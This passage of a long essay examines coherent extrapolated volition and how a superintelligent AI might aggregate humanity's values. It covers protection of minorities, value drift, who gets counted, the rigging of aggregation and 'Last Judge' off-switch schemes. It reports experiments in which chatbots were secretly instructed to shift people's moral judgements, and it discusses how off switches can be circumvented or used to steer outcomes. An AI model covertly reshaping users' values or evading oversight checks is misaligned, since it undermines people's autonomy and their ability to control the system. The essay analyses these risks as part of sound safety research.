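| A random person becomes dictator | −0.01 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Each group gets its worst outcome | −100 | 0 | 100% |

With a random dictator as the baseline, the 1% receive only 2% in this example, although the others would have given up anything to avoid hell. But if the 1% would enjoy hell a hundred times as much as having everything, a 1% chance of it is worth as much to them as having everything, so they will accept nothing less. Doing nothing is a much better baseline because nobody gains by wanting to hurt people. But it favours people who are already comfortable. People who will die without the AI's medicine need a deal far more than healthy people do, so they might have to give up a lot to get one.

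### How far each safeguard reaches

Removing the lottery altogether would bring back the tyranny of the majority. Cederborg considers a solid majority of 51% who would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer. Any method that always chooses the option which beats every other in a head-to-head vote would give the majority what they want. In ordinary politics, they would expect resistance or civil war and wouldn't bother. A superintelligent AI could make the minority suffer without loss or risk to the majority.

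A *supermajority* rule would stop a 51% majority, but it would stop the 80% in Yudkowsky's example only if the threshold were above 80%. A threshold of 95% would still leave up to 400 million people unprotected, and it would make almost any reform impossible, including the abolition of practices as bad as slavery. Yudkowsky also dislikes making compromise the permanent rule for changing the rules, because people who wanted to get rid of it would have to compromise on how to do so.

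A *veto* for every person or group would protect even the smallest minority. Cederborg examines a version in which the AI may do only what everyone considers at least as good as the random-dictator baseline. He argues that no action would qualify, since among billions of people somebody will object to anything, including inaction. For example, a fanatic may consider any outcome that spares the heretics worse than a small chance of punishing them. A veto can work only if it covers a narrower subject. Ines and the fanatic could each veto changes to their own minds, and the AI could always respect both vetoes by leaving their minds alone.

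Cederborg's first proposal filters preferences before they enter the bargaining. A preference about a particular person would count only if it showed concern for her well-being or she approved of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat, because wanting to torture heretics shows no concern for their well-being. But the first condition, like Arbital's fallback, would still count a majority's wish to cure Ines of her ambition for her own good. Only requiring her approval would protect her from changes to her core desires.

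Cederborg's later essay requires that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He thinks limits imposed afterwards are less reliable, because a clever AI that wanted to harm someone could find ways around them. To show that the requirement conflicts with doing what a group wants, he imagines Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everybody else would prefer a Dave who didn't, they feel as strongly as he does, and none of them has any view about autonomy. An AI that serves the group will change Dave, while one that meets the requirement will leave him alone.

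Real people care about autonomy, so a CEV of humanity might well leave Dave's desires unchanged. But he would then keep them only because the majority happened to value his freedom, whereas an entrenched right would protect him even if the majority stopped valuing it.

*Separate domains* would let groups with different values live under different rules. They work well when people mainly want to control their own lives, and plentiful resources would make them easier to provide. A commenter on Cederborg's essay proposes also requiring each person's consent to the outcome they are placed in. This would protect adults who can leave, and it would rule out the private torture chambers if it covered created minds. It would not help someone whose desires the AI had already changed, because she would no longer want to leave.

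### Values that nobody holds yet

Most of these safeguards protect the people who exist when the AI starts, so a majority could still override a minority's values by changing what its children grow up to want. Suppose a fifth of humanity loves competition, and nobody may alter their minds, take their property or cut their incomes. The majority could redesign childhood so that only 70% of the group's children grow up to love competition. If families stay the same size and nobody else comes to love it, the group falls to 14% of the next generation and about 10% of the one after. Under a rule requiring 85% approval, the original group could have blocked any law against competition, but the 14% could not.

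Bargaining could prevent this if the group's delegates cared enough about what its children would value. They might give up money to keep control of their schools. But delegates who cared mainly about their own lives could trade that control for larger pools, and the children who would have loved racing would have no delegates of their own. Even a personal veto over changes to one's desires doesn't help a child who hasn't yet formed the desire. Cederborg's requirement also does little for her, because she can't yet say which preferences about her upbringing the AI should adopt.

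Separate domains protect a minority's values more, since they let parents pass on a way of life, but they could also let parents trap their children in it. A closed community might keep its share of the population for centuries by hiding the alternatives, which would preserve its values but harm its members. Its children need schooling and a real chance to leave, even if many of them do.

So a minority can't fairly demand that its values survive. If Ines's daughter tries racing, finds it dull and takes up the cello, nobody has wronged either of them. But the minority can demand that nobody use the AI to bring about its decline. The test suggested earlier for background conditions applies here, which is whether the majority would still want the new schools if they had no effect on what children came to love. If the schools teach mathematics better, the majority has a reason to want them that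 doesn't depend on making Ines's values disappear. If the majority wants them only because they produce fewer people like Ines, it is doing to the next generation what the right to refuse prevents it from doing to her.

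## Value drift and how far present values may bind the future

A society's values can change without anyone planning it. The change may be *moral progress*, in which people come to hold better values, or *value drift*, a gradual change that the earlier holders would reject and that is not an improvement by any accepted standard. People who fear drift sometimes attempt *lock-in*, fixing values or rules so that later people cannot revise them.

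People with different standards will apply the terms "drift", "lock-in" and "progress" differently to the same events. In early 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. A slaveholder could have seen this as protecting a settled way of life from drift, and an abolitionist as locking in an atrocity. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the states instead ratified an amendment abolishing slavery, which abolitionists called progress but slaveholders presumably did not.

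### A man who distrusts his later self

The same disagreement can arise within one life. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

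Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. This may not hold when the recipient's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker who told a friend never to give him cigarettes begs for one. But the husband's judgement is clear, and he has only changed his mind. Parfit suggests that the wife might still feel bound, since she made her promise to a young man who in a sense no longer exists.

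This suggestion relies on a distinction between two relations that link the stages of a person's life. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* needs only a chain of such links. A man of eighty may remember nothing of being ten and still be continuous with that boy, because on every day in between he remembered the day before. Where connectedness is weak, Parfit finds it natural to speak of earlier and later selves, just as historians divide England's history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods.

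In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) argues that this way of thinking undermines the young man's plan. On Parfit's view, a self can bind only itself by a promise. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young socialist has signed away someone else's inheritance. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so she may not be bound by her younger self's promise. Beck adds that if losing one's ideals amounts to death, she is now a widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

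The main objection is that the more the younger man differs from his older self, the stronger his reason to bind that self, but the weaker his claim to do so. A generation that wants to bind later ones faces the same difficulty.

Readers may side with the wife mainly because they sympathise with the peasants. Suppose the young man had despised the peasants and signed a document evicting them, then become kinder at forty-five and begged his wife to revoke it. Few people would admire her for refusing, although the promise has the same form. In the 1984 version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young socialist calls the man he fears becoming his "corrupted later self", though the older man would probably call the same change growing up.

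Even the original document restricts only what the older man can do with his land. He can still hold and express conservative opinions. If the young man had instead made his wife promise to have a doctor restore his socialism by force, he would have constrained his later self much more, and her promise would be much harder to defend.

### Whether the past may veto the future

Yudkowsky raises the question for whole societies when he considers whether CEV's programmers should look at the predicted outcome before letting the AI act. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be appalled that federal law had forced every state to treat black people as persons. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky thinks any good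 future will contain something that horrifies people now. He suggests humanity might abandon private property, or move everyone's minds into computers whether they like it or not.

Arbital applies the same thought to the ancient Greeks. If they built a CEV and looked at its result before running it, they would see a future without glorious deaths in battle and might well reject it. If they refused on principle to look, an undetected mistake could turn the world into paperclips. A veto would let them block improvements they could not recognise, but it would also be their only protection against an outcome that nobody at any time would want.

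People in the past disagreed with one another, however. The United States of 1800 had nearly 900,000 enslaved people, who did not need two centuries of moral growth to reject slavery. A veto shared with them would have been much less of an obstacle to abolition. Giving the people of 1800 a veto seems wrong partly because one imagines only the free citizens using it.

Denying the Americans of 1800 a veto over the laws of 2000 lets later people live by their own values, but it doesn't entitle a visitor from 2000 to go back and install those values in people living in 1800. Ending slavery required freeing the enslaved over their owners' objections, but not altering the owners' minds. Yudkowsky's example is therefore a good argument for letting later people differ from us, but a much weaker one for making present people agree with them.

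### Judging a change by its cause

Arbital remarks that "every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." Calling a move towards liberal democracy progress assumes we already know the right destination. Asking an AI to forecast what people will believe in a thousand years wouldn't tell us which changes are improvements, because the AI's own actions would affect the answer. Even if it did nothing, people might by then have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while modifying their brains. Arbital therefore proposes judging a change in moral beliefs by its cause, and counts a change as good if it comes from learning new facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better.

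These standards work well in Arbital's small examples. In one, a man who wants revenge on the Capulet family gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. In another, a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes sees a printout of her emotions and learns that she is just bitter towards the people who wear them.

The Greeks are a harder case. New facts might destroy their belief that the gods reward the brave, but someone who knew everything about war could still admire a glorious death. Hearing more arguments would help if the Greeks also heard the replies, which would give them some protection against a single persuasive speaker. Self-knowledge can expose bad motives, but it can also weaken someone's commitment to a good one. A woman who discovered that her honesty began as fear of her father might become less honest, even though the discovery would be a poor reason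 to lie.

Arbital's standards can also miss progress. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. Some supporters had heard new arguments, but many had simply grown up around mixed couples and never seen a reason to object. If familiarity does not count as learning a fact, this part of the change fails the standards. If it does count, getting used to almost anything could qualify as progress.

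### A chain of approved steps

Small changes can also add up. Imagine a society that values private thoughts, in which devices that read minds become cheap.

| Generation | What it adopts | Why it approves | What the first generation would think |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Patients share brain readings with doctors | It prevents strokes | Approves |
| Second | Families share their moods | Quarrels end sooner | Uneasy |
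| Third | Neighbours share their thoughts | Refusing looks suspicious | Objects |
| Fourth | Doctors cure people of wanting privacy | The wish looks like an illness | Horrified |

Each generation knows more about the devices than its parents did, has heard more arguments about them, and can literally see more of its own mind. Each step in the chain could therefore meet all of Arbital's standards, and the fourth generation might sincerely pity the first.

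Parfit's distinction between continuity and connectedness helps explain how small changes between generations can add up to a large one. The generations are continuous because each shares most of its values with the next, but the first and the last are only weakly connected. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of its parents' values and the losses fall at random. The overlap with the first generation is then about 35% after ten steps (0.9¹⁰) and about 12% after twenty.

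CEV's one defence against bad chains is to look ahead for regret. Yudkowsky wants the AI to discover which ordinary practices later people will consider crimes, and his candidates include sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. As he puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." This would have caught slavery but would not catch the mind-reading, because by the fourth generation nobody objects to it. Rules that depend on distance might catch it, since the first generation would find the fourth's wishes hard to accept even after long explanation, but Yudkowsky made those rules optional.

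It would be too strict to forbid every series of value changes that ends in values the people at the start would abhor. That rule would have forbidden the change in values from 1800 to 2000, since many abolitionists welcomed the first step but would have hated where it led.

The two chains differ in how they affect people's ability to object. Over time, and with long setbacks, the American changes gave votes, schooling and a hearing in court to people who had been unable to defend themselves, so more people could contest whatever came next. Each step towards shared thoughts makes objecting harder, and by the last step objecting counts as a disease. People who disagree about privacy or marriage could still agree to watch for changes that make objecting harder. Such a change is only a warning sign, because a society in which everyone is free to object could still talk itself into something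 terrible.

### What AI systems already do to people's values

A chain like this needs something that shifts each generation's values a little. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, an experiment from April 2026, tested whether a five-minute conversation could shift people's values. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. For four of the acts, the participants then talked with a chatbot secretly instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones. For the other four, they talked with a different chatbot about harmless subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

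When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating among 26 people rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average among the 47 people who completed the follow-up fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings barely changed after the harmless chats. The immediate effects ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 in Cohen's d, which is the change divided by the spread of the scores. The largest effect at two weeks was 2.07 according to the abstract and 2.27 according to the results section.

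The paper describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, some of the movement might have occurred because extreme answers usually become less extreme when people answer again. The paper reports further analyses that rule this out. Participants found the two bots about equally likeable and convincing, so they gave no sign of noticing the persuasion. However, an opinion about nepotism is very different from a core desire, and the effects on how much punishment people wanted were inconsistent.

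*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) studied chatbots instructed to help people think without recommending anything. In this preregistered experiment from September 2026, 200 US adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to leave a well-liked city for a better-paid job. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

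Compared with the readers, the people who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The difference came mainly from a rise in self-enhancement (achievement and power), while stated concern for others changed little. By the next task in the same session, the difference had almost disappeared. The conversations took longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect.

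Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In January 2026, *Who's in Charge?* reported an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's value judgements because the user was handing those judgements over to the AI. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The analysis found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, but it could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so it would have missed anyone whose values changed without their noticing. Users also gave more favourable ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

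None of this research followed core desires over years or studied a group openly deciding what to become, so it provides little evidence about where a collective procedure would lead. Another difference is that CEV would model people, whereas these chatbots talked to them, though an AI that gave people information or asked them to review its plans would have to talk to them too. Telling that AI to stay neutral, or finding that users rated it well, would not show that it had left their values alone. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, or again after a delay. An AI that interviewed people to learn what humanity wants would need the same precaution.

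### Slowing drift without stopping change

Yudkowsky's one piece of advice for humanity after the arrival of superintelligence is "Take it sloooow." A waiting period between discussing a change and approving it would remove some passing influences. A day would probably have been enough to remove the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured, but two weeks was not enough for the one in Hong Kong. Waiting also wouldn't address the mind-reading chain, which took four generations. And delay can be cruel when a change would end a wrong. People enslaved in 1800 had no reason to welcome 65 more years of reflection. It makes more sense to go slowly when altering what people value, but to act quickly to stop them from harming one another.

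CEV is meant to keep options open where its forecasts diverge. This rule gives no protection when almost every forecast leads to the same bad outcome, which might happen if sharing thoughts were convenient enough.

Reversibility has the same weakness as the undo button for peacefulness, because a society that has lost a value will seldom want it back. Someone has to keep holding the old value, which is one reason to preserve diversity. If one region had refused the mind-reading devices, the fourth generation could visit it to see what private life was like, and dissenters could move there. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue more generally that free societies are less likely to lock in contested values and may offer better conditions for experiment and moral progress.

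Diversity can hide value drift as well as prevent it. In the American experiment, the people who talked to chatbots moved in a common direction without becoming detectably more alike in what they valued. If everyone shifts by the same amount, the differences between them remain, so a check that measured only variety would not detect the drift.

A periodic review could catch this if it looked back far enough. Every generation in the table would pass a comparison with its parents, but a comparison with the first generation would flag the change by the third. The review could then require people to explain the change publicly and answer those who still objected, without vetoing it. Americans in 2000 could explain their acceptance of interracial marriage by pointing out that the beliefs about race behind the old bans were false. The third generation would have more trouble explaining why a wish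 for privacy is suspicious. The reviewers would still be judging by their own changed values, so they might accept a bad explanation.

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a much larger pause called the *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill doubts that the world will fully achieve this and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He also notes the paradox that people might have to lock in some rules to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

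The economist Robin Hanson, who criticised the idea in 2021, thinks the paradox is fatal. He argues that stopping everyone from taking irreversible steps for centuries would require a very powerful world government, which might never give up its power. Schmidt and Barrett give a related warning about governments that claim emergency powers because the long-term stakes are so high. They point out that a perpetual emergency itself risks locking in bad values.

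Hanson's objection is strong against a pause that one authority enforces everywhere, but weaker against a narrow rule, such as a ban on altering people's core desires without their consent, which would leave them free to trade, move and experiment. Values could drift even during a peaceful long reflection. Over several centuries, the participants would die and their pupils would replace them, so the reflection would itself be a chain of approved steps.

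### What the living may decide for later people

CEV extrapolates the volition of people alive when the AI starts, but their descendants have to live with the result. Schmidt and Barrett discuss political philosophers who consider this a form of domination. On this view, one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere in the other's life, even without using it, and earlier generations have such power over later ones. Tyler John argues that if such power must be legitimate among the living, it must also be legitimate between generations.

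Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments don't rule future people, because future people can repeal or change the laws they inherit. This is a reasonable answer for a tax code, but it fails if a superintelligent AI keeps enforcing the old rules against everyone's objections. It also fails, less obviously, if the AI shapes what later people want, because they would probably see no reason to repeal the policy that shaped them.

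Future people cannot actually consent to what the living do. Schmidt and Barrett mention hypothetical consent as a possible substitute, but here the AI could shape what future people would consent to. If it raised people to love obedience, they would presumably agree that children should learn to obey.

Yudkowsky thinks that some of the most important decisions rightly belong to the living, who can't avoid influencing their descendants. He adds that these decisions are "not beyond the rethinking of future generations", because the people alive now will create, or become, the minds that do the rethinking. But he guesses that the bill of rights he expects from CEV's successor might permanently bind every later system, even if people changed their minds. He suggests that some horrors might be so bad that humanity would rather destroy itself than let its descendants permit them.

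That would be lock-in, and the Congress of 1861 shows how willing people can be to make the wrong thing permanent. Still, a permanent ban on slavery is easier to justify than permanent protection for it, both because slavery is wrong and because the ban keeps people free to speak and to take part in revising everything else. A permanent ban on changing people's core desires without their consent has a similar justification. It would not make anyone's desires permanent, and later people who thought the ban foolish could each agree to be changed.

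## Who is counted, who can rig the procedure and who can stop it

A ban on changing people's core desires without their consent would come from outside coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because the programmers would have to add it before the AI consulted anyone. They must also decide in advance whose wishes the AI will consult. Under CEV, it would consult every human alive when it starts, including newborn babies and people who have never heard of computers, but not animals, the dead or anyone not yet born.

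### Why only living humans

Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, extrapolated humans will realise this and protect animals anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things, such as to rule over other animals that are suffering. Third, people who care about animals can use their share of influence to protect them, and it isn't obviously fair to give these people extra help against those who don't care.

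As Arbital notes, the first two reasons would also justify excluding everyone but the engineers. The engineers could say that including the rest of humanity might be a mistake, that other people's extrapolated wishes might be horrible, and that the engineers' own idealised selves will look after everybody else if that is right. Arbital replies that other mammals aren't paying for the project or allowing it to proceed, and won't get angry with people who try to take over the world, whereas humans might. "Everyone alive" is therefore a *Schelling point*, an option that rivals can settle on because it stands out.

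Arbital leaves out the dead for the same reason. The physicist Leo Szilard, it says, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for ignoring him. Arbital does admit that the extrapolated wishes of the dead would probably be less alien than those of any other excluded group, and that some of the dead contributed to the work.

This explains why nobody needs to fear the dead, but it doesn't show that we owe them nothing. Rawls thought that people need principles of justice when, among other things, they have roughly similar powers and none can dominate the rest. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that these conditions explain why it is rational for people to accept shared political rules, and that artificial persons could profoundly change them. If only those who could cause trouble had a claim to be counted, a superintelligent AI that nobody could resist would owe nothing to any human.

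To its credit, Arbital doesn't apply this test consistently. It includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't obstruct an AI project either, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. The second reason applies equally to someone born a year after the AI starts.

Including future people is difficult, however, because the AI's actions affect which of them will exist. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, discusses a version of this problem in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). If humans would rather not become technologically enhanced "posthumans", posthumans may come to exist only if the AI's designers give weight in advance to the posthumans' wish to exist. Future people could also be so numerous that the wishes of the living would hardly matter. Limiting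 what the living may do to later people is easier than giving later people votes.

The AI can include infants, but a six-month-old has no views about how the world should be run, so the AI must model her growing up. If it models each infant as her own parents would raise her, a couple with five small children may in effect get several extra votes. If it models some other upbringing, those extra votes go to whoever chooses that upbringing. Baum expects a similar difficulty for anyone who cannot express their values, since somebody has to choose who speaks for them.

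A commenter on the Arbital page disputes that giving everyone alive equal weight is a natural point of agreement. Alice might favour it, but Bob wants to include every creature that the AI could extrapolate, and Dennis wants to include everyone who has ever lived. Carol, who is rich, thinks that influence should match people's present power. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to prevent conflict, each person should get enough influence that they don't fight the project. But equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

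This is a strong objection to equal weighting as a peace treaty. Equal weighting is easier to defend as fair, but its defenders then need to explain why fairness applies only to the living. Yudkowsky has a good reason for refusing to give wiser or kinder people more weight. Programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the procedure would be "taking over the world by proxy".

### Choices that come before any collective preference

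Baum divides the designers' choices into *standing* (whose values count), *measurement* (how the AI finds out what each person values) and *aggregation* (how it combines the results). A group has no collective preference until someone has settled all three, so the designers can't settle them by asking what the group prefers. He compares this to the problem of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote", as when men in the United States and other countries voted to let women vote.

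Yudkowsky would answer that CEV can correct its own starting point, for instance by letting living humans decide later whether to include chimpanzees. Women's suffrage supports him to some extent, since all-male electorates did eventually admit women. But women could march and argue for the vote, which chimpanzees can't do. An electorate can also use its power to exclude more people.

How preferences are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, which makes future gains more valuable than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worthless. Some of the variation came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it apparently came from how the studies measured it. Depending on the method, an AI could save for the distant future or spend everything on people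 alive today.

Baum doubts that the idealised values CEV measures are always better than the values people already hold. He mentions the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, a view few people hold before they study philosophy. If most idealised people came to agree with Benatar, CEV might treat the wish for children as a desire people would be better off losing. An AI that consulted ordinary opinion would almost certainly leave the wish alone.

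### Manufacturing agreement

Anyone who can influence whose values are counted, how they are measured or how they are combined can influence what the procedure concludes humanity wants. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) distinguishes between rigging the system's design and manipulating the society whose values it measures.

| | Rigging the design | Rigging the society |
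|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | – |

Designers can rig a system without doing anything that looks unfair. Several ethically defensible rules exist for each design choice, so designers can work out which rule favours them, adopt it and defend it on ethical grounds.

Someone could also rig the society by killing some of the people in it. Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the killers' values. He argues that genocide has already biased the count in this way by greatly reducing the number of Indigenous people, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations. Such killings make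 it seem less neutral to leave out the dead.

Someone can manufacture agreement without killing anyone by changing people's values before the AI measures them. Suppose Ines lives on an island of 1,000 people that will start a CEV in five years. The AI will act on any wish that at least 80% of the extrapolated islanders share. If it started today, it would find 600 in favour of removing the desire to outrank others and 400 against, so it would do nothing. But the island's main employers want that desire gone. For five years they hire only people who take a drug that permanently dulls it, and 250 of the 400 take the drug because they need the work. The AI then measures everyone correctly, finds 850 in favour and follows its rule by removing the desire from the remaining 150, including Ines.

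Baum suggests that CEV may escape attempts to manipulate people's present values, though it may face other kinds of manipulation. This is plausible for lies, because the *knew more* clause would correct them, but knowing more may not undo the effects of the drug. If the AI tells the modelled islanders exactly what their employers did, some will be furious and want their ambition back, but others won't miss it, and the plan needs only 200 of the 250 to stay changed. Extrapolation therefore gives manipulators a reason to change people's core desires instead of deceiving them. The AI could produce the same effect itself by changing some people after one round of extrapolation and consulting them in the next.

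The designers could prevent this by extrapolating the islanders as they were before the drug. But someone has to choose the date, and an earlier date also discards what people have learned since. Baum defines manipulation as any action that moves a society's combined values in a direction the person acting prefers. His definition covers forced assimilation and also ethics teaching, which he thinks is usually good.

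Baum offers three ways to tell good manipulation from bad. One can ask whether an existing collective procedure supports it, whether it improves standing, measurement or aggregation, or whether it is good according to an ethical theory that doesn't depend on collective choice. Killing opponents shows why the third is necessary. If only living people have standing, a murder doesn't make the count less accurate. A democracy's laws would forbid it, but a dictatorship's laws don't come from a collective choice. In the island case, the employers' programme fails Ammann's test because the workers did not direct the change and could not undo it. That verdict depends on a view about legitimate value change that could not have come from the islanders' combined values, which the drug has already altered.

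### The Last Judge

Programmers who worry about a rigged or mistaken result could have it checked before letting the AI act. Yudkowsky suggests that they might appoint a *Last Judge*, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would inspect the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital describes the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer. If they knew what the judge had seen, they could adjust the procedure until it gave them the future they wanted.

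The arrangement balances the two dangers the Greeks faced: missing a disastrous mistake and blocking a good future that offends them. Yudkowsky would want the religious terrorists in his thought experiment to keep expecting their religion to triumph, because they might be tempted to interfere if they learned that everyone would become an atheist. Arbital adds that the predicted future could contain material that hacks the mind of anyone who looks at it. The judge might then approve the future because looking at it had changed her values.

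Yudkowsky says programmers may refuse to run CEV but may not steer it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He argues that refusing leaves humanity no worse off than before. The distinction is reasonable, but it is less clear-cut if people are dying of diseases the AI could cure, or if someone else is about to start a worse AI.

People can also use an off switch to steer the future if they can refuse one procedure after another. Yudkowsky equates his limit of about three attempts to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (one bit is a choice between two equally likely options). Sixteen attempts would give them four bits. If a programmer secretly wants a kind of future that one procedure in ten would produce, the chance that at least one attempt produces it is about 27% with three attempts and about 81% with sixteen.

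Making many attempts would be dangerous even if the programmers were honest. Arbital points out that after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

The judge's single answer also gives little protection to minorities. Suppose she sees a future without disease, war or poverty, in which the AI has removed the ambition of a few thousand people like Ines. She can't reject that change and approve the rest. If she says no, billions of people may lose an excellent future, so she will probably say yes. The designers could tell her to refuse any outcome in which the AI changes people's core desires without their consent. This would leave her less room to impose her own tastes, but the designers would have written a right into the procedure after all, and relied on a human to enforce it.

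Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that, even with a judge, people still need to work out in advance whether the AI's goal is a good one. The off switch might not work. Reckless people might remove it because they were sure their goal was right. Sensible people might disable it after repeated refusals if they thought the judge was malfunctioning and feared that a rival would launch something worse.

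Cederborg is mainly interested in a judge who works as designed and still approves a terrible goal. Unlike Yudkowsky's judge, his is an extrapolated person. The designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they misunderstand what a human mind is, so the result isn't really Steve. It understands exactly what has gone wrong. But because it didn't come from a human, it feels uncomfortable about vetoing a plan that humans made, and it lets the AI start. Steve wouldn't have stopped the AI either, because he doesn't see what is wrong with its goal. The AI raises no objection because it is doing what its designers told it to.

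This chain of events may be unlikely, but it illustrates a general problem. If the designers base both the AI's goal and the judge on the same mistake about extrapolation, the judge may be unable to detect the mistake. An ordinary human judge avoids that problem, but may not understand the future she is inspecting. Cederborg doesn't oppose having a judge. He compares one to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sensible driver but dangerous to one who thinks it makes crashes harmless.

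### The contributors' vote

Arbital's full answer to the "selfish bastards" problem is a three-stage scheme in which nobody has to look at the result.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. If any extrapolated person worries about whether the result will pass inspection, the AI deletes that worry, so that the coming vote can't influence what people want.
2. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They vote yes or no on the first result, but can't amend it. They must ignore whether they would prefer one of the later options and consider only whether this result is too horrible to allow. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
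3. If they vote no, the AI turns to the fallback, which extrapolates everyone again without the motives that would disregard others. The contributors vote on it in the same way. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people decide what to do next.

Arbital defends the vote on the principle that "Our own power may not be used against us", meaning that the contributors are not obliged to run a machine they would regret having built. This is a good argument for letting them refuse, as a builder may refuse to build a torture chamber even if most of the town wants one. Arbital also makes it hard for them to steer the outcome by barring amendments and tactical voting. They can still bring about any of three results (everyone's wishes, the fallback or a shutdown), which is about the same 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky's three attempts allow.

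Weighting votes by contribution is harder to defend. If a single investor supplied 60% of the contributions, his idealised self could presumably decide the vote alone. Arbital leaves open whether to measure contribution by what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or how much they did relative to what they could have done. Each measure would give control to different people. If the vote rests on each contributor's right not to take part in something terrible, it is unclear why a large donor should have more of that right than a junior engineer.

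The idealised contributors also vote in place of the real ones, which is odd because the right to withdraw from a project belongs to the people working on it. If the engineers were appalled by a plan to remove people's ambition but their idealised selves approved of it, the AI would go ahead, using the engineers' work for something they had refused to do. To prevent this, the actual contributors would need their own off switch, which would bring back the temptation to meddle.

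Even a fair vote could not authorise everything in the result. The contributors can vote no, which withholds their own help and leaves Ines as she is. If they vote yes, they drop their own objections, but they can't consent for her. Their vote is therefore legitimate as an additional safeguard, but it can't replace the consent of the people the AI would change.

### Constraints that even idealised wishes cannot override

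All of these safeguards depend on somebody's judgement of the result. We could instead forbid certain actions in advance, whatever idealised humanity wants. Baum suggests a mixed system in which an outside ethical standard limits what collective choice can do. In his example, an AI aims mainly to maximise the total quality of people's experience and follows their collective wishes where this reduces that total only slightly. That standard would protect core desires poorly, because the AI could have reason to make Marta stop caring about her father if she enjoyed the videos enough.

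In June 2026, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan proposed a different set of limits in *Position*. Their AI would try to solve people's actual problems, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. It could not break these constraints to get better results. Even if lying about a treatment would make a patient healthier, the AI would have to find an honest way to help or decline. Above this "floor", it would adapt to people's differing values.

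These constraints would stop an AI from secretly changing people by lying to them, which CEV might allow. But if the law permitted the change, they wouldn't protect Ines from an AI that openly told her what it was about to do. Kazeev and Phan's lawfulness constraint mostly concerns whether authorities apply rules predictably and to everyone, and a law requiring all citizens to give up their ambition could meet that standard. Protecting her would require another constraint against changing people's core desires without their consent.

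One objection is that someone must choose the constraints. Kazeev and Phan consider the charge that theirs come from the Western Enlightenment, and admit that any defence they give belongs to some tradition. They reply that each constraint has a benchmark outside people's preferences. For example, the AI's accuracy is judged against the facts, and its honesty against its own internal estimates. Views about gender roles have no such benchmark, so an AI could only add up what people think.

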